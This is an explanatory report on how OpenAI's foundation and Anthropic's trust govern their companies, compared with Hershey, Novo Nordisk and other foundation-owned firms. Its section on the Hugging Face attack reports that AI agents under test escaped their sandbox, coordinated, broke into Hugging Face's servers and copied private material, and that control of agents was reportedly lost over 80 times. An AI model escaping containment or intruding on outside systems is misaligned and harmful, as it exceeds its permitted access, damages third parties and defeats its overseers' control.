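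### Who owns the company and who elects its board

When the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, the foundation held 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion.

The foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which only it holds. These shares give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, even if the foundation's 26% stake changes. Novo Nordisk's A shares instead carry extra votes, and its foundation needs a majority of votes to control the company.

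The foundation can remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that a two-thirds shareholder vote can too, though shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the closing, those other shareholders had 74% of the shares. If every share voted and the foundation opposed a removal, investors would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 out of 74), which was impossible without Microsoft's. The foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could not take over the board this way, but they could still remove a director they thought gave the mission too much weight.

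The warrant gives the foundation a financial interest in fast growth. It pays out if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would make OpenAI worth over $5 trillion even if it never issued another share. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the foundation's safety committee towards releasing models quickly. The 26% stake already creates a weaker version of this incentive. Hershey's trustees and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have also always gained when their companies did well, but OpenAI's foundation has to judge whether the product is too dangerous to sell.

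### Two documents

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), dated October 27, is a contract. Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object as long as the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to ask the court for a remedy.

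Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a statement of no objection to the transaction, based on commitments that match California's almost point by point. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

The table gives the main conditions and what had become of them by early December 2026.

| Subject | What the attorneys general required | Position after a year |
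|---|---|---|
| Control | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | In force |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | In the company's charter; outsiders cannot see how directors apply it |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the foundation board can require safeguards and halt releases | Two formal requests for delay, by its chair's account |
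| Committee chair | Sits on the foundation board but not the company board, whose meetings the chair may attend | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist |
| Foundation-only directors | At least two, including the chair, within a year | Kolter and Paul Christiano |
| Resources | The company provides the staff, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Contract unpublished; no known staff for oversight |
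| Reporting | A public report on the mission at least once a year | No sign of a first report |
| Notice | 21 days' warning before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker Class N rights | No known occasion for it |

### The mission as the only consideration

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance shareholders' interests against the public's, but OpenAI's directors may not do so when they decide questions of safety and security. For example, if testers saw some risk that a model would help criminals, the directors would have to ignore an extra $2 billion that OpenAI could earn by releasing it in March instead of June.

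The rule is strong on paper but has two weaknesses. First, nobody has published a definition of "safety and security". The rule surely covers releasing a dangerous model, but it may not cover lobbying against a safety law, and Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not clearly doing so. Second, the rule bans a motive, and a determined director can usually find another one that leads to the same decision. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that the March release serves this mission because the money will pay for safety research or keep OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals.

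A mission this broad also does little to distinguish one developer from another. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, quotes nearly the same aim from Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company. OpenAI's published charter is more specific. In it, the company promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping that rival. The attorneys general made OpenAI adopt the charter as its principles, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the directors more firmly.

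Critics have also pointed to changes in how OpenAI words its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had dropped the word "safely". That change was to the mission summary in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024. The memorandum defines the mission by the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the shorter summary does not alter the directors' duties, though the omission is still a concern.

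### What the committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract with the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Neither the Guardian's trust nor Mozilla's foundation has this much power over a product.

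The committee's full powers are set out in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024. OpenAI has not published the resolution, and the contract with the company is also private. California has a right to see the contract and any material change to it.

The committee can be no more independent than the foundation board that appoints it. The chair is the only member who has to stay off the company board. A majority of the foundation's directors could replace the other members or narrow the committee's authority, and the memorandum would only require them to tell California before changing the committee's authority. If Kolter and Christiano alone opposed such a change, they would lose by nine votes to two.

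### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence of the committee's work comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, challenged its turn away from its nonprofit origins. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information before its final review had caused delays many other times. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a review of OpenAI's first year, which lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote in September.

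Kolter's testimony is better evidence than exists for most foundation boards, because he gave it under oath and it shows a nonprofit committee making a company wait to sell a product. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee may also have made the two requests before October 2025, since it already had the power to do so. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked for delays the company could easily accept.

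Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, made the foundation sound less involved when he testified. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the committee. Still, the attorneys general had let the restructuring go ahead on the understanding that the nonprofit would oversee safety.

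### Money without staff

The New York Times put the foundation's assets at $167 billion in December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, when Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) described plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.6% of its December assets. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

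The foundation's hires were for grants and general operations. As of September, Not For Private Gain could find nobody whose job was to help the foundation oversee the company, and the foundation had no chief executive. The committee's members are part-time directors with other careers, but they review very complicated products.

The agreement entitles the foundation to staff, research and access to models from the company without paying, so its terms do not explain this shortage. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation board decides, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent. The foundation could ask for 50 engineers to support the committee, and the company would have to supply them if the foundation board judged the request reasonable. If the committee lacks help, the most likely reason is that the foundation board has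 not asked for it. Nine of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company, which would lose the engineers.

### Three new directors

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the choice as preparation for a stock market listing. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

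The foundation-only seat went to Paul Christiano, whose appointment OpenAI announced on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded a nonprofit research center and advised the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend company board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He kept his government post, where he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

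*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, quotes a post in which Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining the board because he thought OpenAI could greatly reduce that risk if it rose to the occasion. Hershey's trustees and Mozilla's directors have seldom recruited anyone so publicly worried about the organization.

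Christiano's appointment met the condition without changing the balance of power. The table shows the foundation's directors after it.

| Seats | Directors |
|---|---|
| Foundation board only (2) | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |
| Both boards (9) | Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |

The overlap is 82%. To follow Denmark's code, at least six of the 11 would have to stay off the company board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument is fair for routine decisions but weakest when the two aims conflict, which is when the foundation's control matters most.

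The nine directors must attend yearly training on the duties they owe to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so a company employee helps teach the foundation's directors how to stay loyal to the foundation.

### Which directors are independent?

The attorneys general also required a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have a relationship that might compromise their judgment, but the company board decides whether a relationship does so. Before the 2026 appointments, OpenAI counted every foundation director except Altman as independent.

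Not For Private Gain sets a stricter standard for director independence. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Counting Altman, Vélez and Vince, six of the nine company directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

Documents from *Musk v. Altman* added to these concerns. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, describes OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth over $2 billion. A director's stake does not prove that OpenAI paid too much, and OpenAI may have needed the chips at almost any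 price. But the memorandum requires only that OpenAI have conflict-of-interest policies. OpenAI has not published the details of its policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directors followed it.

### The Hugging Face attack

On the day it announced Vélez and Vince, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and copying private material.

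OpenAI had earlier warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, its staff linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI realized its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

What the committee knew at each of these points is not public. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation, which describes the committee's role only after the event. As of early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, according to Сизов.

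The agreement's most specific power, to halt a release, would have been of little use because these models had not been released. But the committee's authority also covers model development, and it could probably have required OpenAI to suspend the tests if someone had told it about the warnings. The memorandum may not have guaranteed that anyone would. Under one clause, Kolter has a right to whatever management shares with the company board. If managers treated the events of June 27 and July 4 as technical problems and told neither board, that clause would not have given him a right to hear of them.

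The committee's next big decision was about Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing in August until they met stricter security rules, and released the model in early September. The committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably approved this one, but it has not published its reasons.

### California's lawsuit

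On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The suit does not appear to depend on the 2025 agreement. The complaint's summary does not mention the memorandum, the committee or the rule that only the mission counts. The suit invokes California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and its public nuisance law (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Both laws apply to any business, which fits the state's argument that OpenAI should bear the costs of its experiments.

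The choice probably makes the case easier. To win under charity law, Bonta would have to show that directors failed in their duties, which might require private minutes and proof of what each director knew. He can argue that OpenAI created a public nuisance without that proof. The memorandum expressly reserves his other rights, so he is free to make this argument, and he could still use the memorandum as evidence. A violation of charity law can also count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law, so the foundation's conduct could still become part of the case.

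Bonta is asking for court orders and civil penalties. The claims on the complaint's first page do not include removing directors. Any penalty the foundation paid would come out of charitable money.

The lawsuit also raises doubts about the openness promised in the agreement. Foundation directors must be available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, senior executives must be available every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations. But Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may well contest this account, but if it is accurate, neither the regular meetings nor the subpoenas gave the state the information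 it needed.

### The first annual report

The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around October 28, 2026, though the memorandum gives no exact date and OpenAI could argue that a report before the end of 2026 would be on time. Not For Private Gain found no report in early September, and none appears to have come out by early December.

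The report's contents may matter more than its date. Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, points out that a public benefit corporation's own board decides what to report about its public benefit. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to report how it defines safety and security, when the committee has used its powers, what staff the committee has, and when it learned of the summer's incidents. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets.

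### OpenAI and its critics

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the restructuring, stresses that the foundation controls the company and shares its mission. The foundation credits the attorneys general with strengthening its governance and has said that it is stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company also let four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, place assessors inside it. The assessors may tell the public more than the committee has, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The attorneys general did not require the assessments, so OpenAI can presumably stop them.

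Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments in September. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mainly because the lawyers involved, who had followed the case closely, saw no public sign of a breach. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three, which concern putting the mission first in safety decisions, resources for the foundation and independent directors. One was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due.

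The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum for nonprofit control but not the intent. The report card probably comes from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which opposed the restructuring. In May 2026, the Economic Security Project published the coalition's call for Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. These critics tend to interpret gaps in the record as bad signs, but OpenAI could fill most of those gaps by publishing documents it already has.

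### What Hershey's trustees had to accept and OpenAI's directors did not

Pennsylvania's 2016 settlement with the Hershey trustees was mostly about the people on the board. OpenAI's agreement is mostly about its powers.

| Hershey's terms, 2016 | OpenAI's terms, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ten years' service at most, with one extra year in exceptional cases | No limit |
| Five named trustees had to leave | Nobody had to leave |
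| A ceiling on directors' pay | No ceiling |
| At most three trustees on the chocolate company's board | At least two foundation directors off the company board |
| 30 days' notice to the state of each nominee | No notice of nominees |
| Yearly evaluation of each member | Yearly training for directors on both boards |
| Regular reports to the state on the school | Regular meetings with the state and a yearly public report |
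| No rule about the chocolate company's products | A committee that can stop a product's release |

Pennsylvania was investigating trustees who had stayed too long and spent too much, whereas Bonta and Jennings were reviewing a transaction that they could go to court to stop. They used that leverage to protect the nonprofit's control, mission and money.

A pay ceiling is probably the least important omission, because none of the main complaints about OpenAI's directors concerns their fees. Their outside business interests involve far larger sums, which a ceiling would not limit. The absence of a term limit will matter more as time passes. Altman has been a director for most of the years since OpenAI's founding in 2015, and D'Angelo since 2018, so Hershey's rule would soon force out Altman and then D'Angelo. A board that has to understand advanced AI has reason to keep experienced people,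 but Christiano's appointment suggests that new people with the right knowledge are available.

Forcing directors out in 2025 would have been hard to justify, because most of them had joined after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 and nobody had shown that they had done anything wrong. But the agreement has the same weakness as Hershey's 2013 settlement, because the directors who negotiated the terms with the attorneys general also interpret them.

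The most useful term to copy would be advance notice of board nominees. With 30 days' notice, Bonta and Jennings could have asked in June 2026 why two customers of OpenAI should join both boards. Instead, they are entitled to 21 days' notice of a few drastic changes, which they cannot veto. OpenAI must pay for the experts they hire, which helps, but three weeks is a short time to examine the sale of control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Their review of the last drastic change took more than a year.

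The memorandum is a contract, so Bonta cannot add such terms unless OpenAI agrees. The lawsuit may give him a reason to ask again, as a second investigation did for Pennsylvania at Hershey.

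## How does Anthropic's trust compare with the older ones?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but it owns no part of the business, and the seven co-founders have a majority of the votes on nearly everything else. The Scott Trust and most Danish industrial foundations have far more control over their companies. Like the Scott Trust, Anthropic's trust chooses its own members and answers to no state supervisor. Its trustees gain nothing when the company earns more, which makes them more neutral than Hershey's trustees or OpenAI's foundation.

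### One share and four directors

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements designed to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The company's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

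The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects and removes the directors in four of them through a single Class T share. The share carries no other votes on general matters and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive or stop a product themselves, so they have to find directors who will.

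Those directors have the same duties as the rest of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's may weigh shareholders' interests against that purpose even in safety decisions.

The trust also has a right to advance warning of some decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's reading of the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares as examples. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and reports that the trust can block important decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through the directors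 it elects.

### Two vacancies

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move raises the same doubt about independence as Mozilla's hiring of its own directors.

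The other vacancy mattered more, because it was on the company board. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and, loops infers, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and in early October the trust still had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For at least four months, the trust had the right to a majority of the board but lacked one because the trustees had not filled the seat.

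The trust's directors do have some important posts. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, and Hastings was the lead independent director. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, chairs the board and sits on the committee that handles nominations. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, so the trust, which was created to check management, has made it easier for a manager to join the committee.

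### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). The company now has five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
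| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

The Class F share decides who gets the three board seats that the trust does not fill, and no issue of new shares can dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). For example, if 60% of the Class A votes support a candidate and the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the candidate wins. But if four of the seven founders agreed to oppose the candidate, the candidate would lose even if every other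 shareholder supported the candidate.

The seven founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders together own about 10% of that total. They have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the shares and the same 50.1% of the votes.

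The Class F share disappears once at least five of the seven founders have been out of their joint company for 90 days. From then on, Class A shareholders would elect the three directors. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace it. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust's relative power will grow when the founders leave, perhaps decades from now.

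Under Delaware law, a sale of Anthropic by merger would generally need approval from the board and then from the shareholders. The trust's directors could block it in the board vote if their four seats were full, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

### When founders and trustees disagree

*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported in September that the company planned to give employees a special class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. A disputed appointment or removal can now go to an employee vote. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

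Anthropic has given its staff an unusual check. Danish employees elect some directors, but they do not settle disputes between a foundation and its company. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff have a legal way to express the same opinion, which is better than a mass resignation.

Employees would probably side with the founders, since they work for them, may have joined because of them, and often own shares in the company. If Anthropic's trustees wanted to slow down a profitable product and the founders did not, the trustees would have to persuade people whose work and savings depended on that product. The trust's position would be much stronger in a dispute that split the founders or alarmed the staff.

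### What became of the investors' override?

Anthropic called the trust an experiment when announcing it, and said that large enough majorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had not published how large the majorities had to be.

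*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about an older version of the certificate, quotes a clause that could be satisfied by 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own. The clause could also be satisfied by a set of separate votes, including half of the earliest preferred stock, 75% of the other voting preferred stock, and a share of the founders' votes. It was unclear whether this was the override Anthropic had described, because another clause seemed to let the Class T share last until the trust chose to convert it.

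By September 2026 the certificate contained no override, according to loops. Converting the Class T share required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any remaining way for investors to end the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, which loops had not seen but presumed to contain such a provision.

If 85% of general votes were still enough to override the trust, public investors could never reach that figure without the founders, who have 50.1%. The founders would need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The trust's main rivals for control are now the founders, who created it, and it is much safer from investors than its early critics feared.

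### Compared with the Scott Trust and a Danish foundation

| | Anthropic's trust | Scott Trust | Danish industrial foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its control | A new share that the company issued | The Scott family's gift of its shares | The founder's irrevocable gift |
| What it owns | One share without a claim on profits | The whole company and an endowment | Enough shares to control the company, usually with dividends |
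| Company directors it elects | Four of seven | All | Usually all except those whom employees elect |
| Who chooses its members | The trustees, for one year at a time | The directors, normally for five years | Usually the directors; employees may elect some |
| Limits on private gain | Arrangements to keep trustees from having a financial interest | No dividends, and modest fees | Fees that the supervisor can reduce |
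| State supervisor | None | None | The Danish Business Authority |
| Consent needed to change its purpose | Set by a trust agreement that was unpublished in October 2026 | Possibly only that of the five directors who hold the shares | The supervisor's |

Anthropic's founders gave the trust the power to elect a majority of the board, then acquired a majority of the general votes for themselves before the listing. This was not the kind of gift that creates a Danish foundation, whose founder can stay influential but does not usually hold a separate block of votes larger than everyone else's.

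The trust's lack of money makes it easier for trustees to be impartial but harder for them to pay for oversight. Suppose a safety delay cut the value of an AI developer by $10 billion. A foundation with 26% of the shares, as OpenAI's had in 2025, would lose $2.6 billion that it could have given to good causes. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing, so its trustees can judge the delay on its merits. But a Danish foundation can use its dividends to hire analysts, commission outside reviews or sue. The Class T share pays no dividends, so the trust must get money for such work from somewhere else, and the most obvious source is the company it oversees.

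Anthropic's trustees, like Hershey's, face re-election by their colleagues every year, so a majority could vote out a dissenter sooner than at the Scott Trust.

### Who could replace a failing group of trustees?

If three of the four trustees stopped paying attention and let the founders suggest every director, the fourth could object but would be outvoted and might not be re-elected. The directors the trust had elected would have no power over the trustees. The founders could intervene but would have no reason to, since the trustees' failure would suit them.

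Few parties can ask a court to enforce Anthropic's trust. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, but Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The lawyers did not give the thresholds. The trust is supposed to restrain the company and its stockholders, so they would have good reason to sue trustees who were too strict and little reason to sue trustees who were too lenient.

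A state attorney general might step in if Anthropic's trust held charitable assets, as OpenAI's foundation does. But the trust holds one share that pays nothing, in a for-profit company, so it is doubtful that an attorney general has the authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a listed company for misleading investors but does not judge whether the company's trustees are serving humanity. Neither an attorney general nor the Commission can remove board members by its own order, as the Danish supervisor can.

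Outsiders would also struggle to notice the failure. When loops wrote in early October, the trust agreement was private and the trust had no duty to file anything about itself. A separate Voting Agreement, to which the trust is a party, was also private and might restrict which directors the trust can choose. The Wall Street Journal still described the trust's rules as undisclosed on October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the filing, which included 33 exhibits, made much of the structure public. But securities law requires disclosure for the benefit of investors, who may care less than the public does about how trustees judge one another. The Scott Trust publishes its governance framework even though it is not a listed company.

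### The case for the design

Anthropic wants to be able to give up some profit without investors replacing its leaders, which is difficult for an ordinary company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company before the listing, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in decades. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The trust is supposed to act as a check on the founders and remain in place after they are gone.

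A public benefit corporation can also refuse a bid that an ordinary board might feel obliged to accept. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, he offered so much that their duties to shareholders pushed them to sell.

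The design also tries to avoid a repeat of OpenAI's crisis. Time reported that on the weekend of the crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its lawyer, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. His answer is more convincing now than it was then. The trustees are one step removed from the chief executive, and a sudden dismissal would need the support of directors with experience of running large companies. The founders could also appeal to the staff without anyone having to resign. These features would also make it harder to remove a chief executive who deserved to be dismissed.

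### Objections from investors and safety advocates

Investors complain that they have paid for a company they cannot influence. Anthropic warns them that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. Large funds have opposed such arrangements for years, but they often buy the shares anyway. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, in which technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns are reassuring about founder control in general, but they are less relevant to a company whose directors may put safety ahead of earnings and whose founders plan to give away most of their shares.

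Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that the trust will not restrain the company when it matters. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and influenced by investors, and complains that at least one director elected by the trust showed no concern about AI's threat to human survival. The prospectus makes the charge about investors less convincing but adds support to the charge of weakness, because the founders can overrule the trust with the staff's support.

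Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees' careers support him, since they come from global health, defense policy, economics and physics, and none has worked mainly on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who has worked mainly on AI safety, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's foundation board. Anthropic could reply that trustees need judgment and independence more than technical knowledge, since the company employs many safety researchers. But trustees who rely on those researchers will hear about a problem only if the staff tell them, and in a dispute with the founders they would need to know whom to believe. They could fill the empty fifth seat with someone who has the expertise to judge.

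## Are foundation-owned companies the right precedent for AI developers?

Foundation-owned companies are only partly the right precedent for AI developers. They are good precedents for how a controlling board should choose its members and who can correct it. They help much less with the hardest decision at an AI developer, which is whether to give up a large profit because the product might hurt people. Hershey's trustees and the Novo Nordisk Foundation seldom face that choice, since they need their companies to earn money. Mozilla and the Guardian put their purpose into the product, but neither has outside investors. Fried and Reiter think that only one company before OpenAI, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, combined a costly mission with investors who wanted a return, and they consider it a disaster.

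### Two reasons to control a company

Eldar and Ørberg divide nonprofit-controlled businesses into two models. In the *income-generating* model, the nonprofit controls a company for the dividends, which fund its charitable work, and the company behaves much like its competitors. Their paper *Is It Really About Purpose?* compares such nonprofits to families who live off a family firm. Owning one company is riskier than owning many, but a controlling owner can still take dividends in a recession, when the holder of a broad portfolio might have to sell shares at low prices.

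Foundation ownership suits some companies better than others. The Wellcome Trust sold its drug company after finding that the company's need for research money clashed with its own need for grant money. The Novo Nordisk Foundation rejected several mergers and backed risky research on a new kind of diabetes drug after Roche and Eli Lilly had dropped similar projects. That research led to Ozempic and Wegovy.

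In the *socially oriented* model, the nonprofit controls a company to make it do something that an ordinary owner would probably stop because of the cost. For example, the Greyston Bakery hires people without interviews or background checks, and the nonprofit that owns it makes sure the policy lasts. The nonprofit may take no dividends.

An income-generating company's profits may never reach the good cause they are meant to fund. In 1982, before Denmark regulated its industrial foundations, 64% of them paid out nothing. A socially oriented company may instead neglect its mission to chase profit, which is harder to detect than missing dividends because dividends are easy to count.

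The table sorts companies by model and by whether they have outside investors. Triodos is a Dutch bank that lends to environmental and social projects, and Cafédirect is a British fair-trade coffee company. Eldar and Ørberg do not classify the Guardian or Ben & Jerry's, but both companies fit the socially oriented model. The Guardian is an extreme case because its owner's endowment pays for the product.

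| | No outside investors | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|
| The business earns money for the mission | Newman's Own, Rolex | Hershey, Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg |
| The product, or how the company makes it, is the mission | Mozilla, the Guardian, Greyston Bakery | Ben & Jerry's, Triodos, Cafédirect, Anthropic, OpenAI before 2025 |

### Where an AI developer belongs

Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring moved it towards the income-generating model, partly because the nonprofit now holds ordinary shares and plans to spend the proceeds on good causes. But its safety committee can still stop a release, so OpenAI is a mixture of the two models.

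Patagonia is also a mixture, but its two aims conflict less sharply. At OpenAI, a model release that pays for the foundation's grants may also cause the harm the grants are meant to reduce. Kurie points out that the foundation's initial $25 billion plan includes money for "AI resilience", which covers risks from OpenAI's own models.

Running an AI developer purely to earn income for its foundation would be a mistake. The Carlsberg Foundation funds science with profits from beer, which harms some drinkers and the people around them. The income-generating model does not require the foundation to reduce beer sales. Eldar and Ørberg doubt that Carlsberg or Ikea follows stricter environmental or labor standards than its rivals do. A foundation that treated an AI developer the same way could give billions to hospitals and leave safety entirely to the company.

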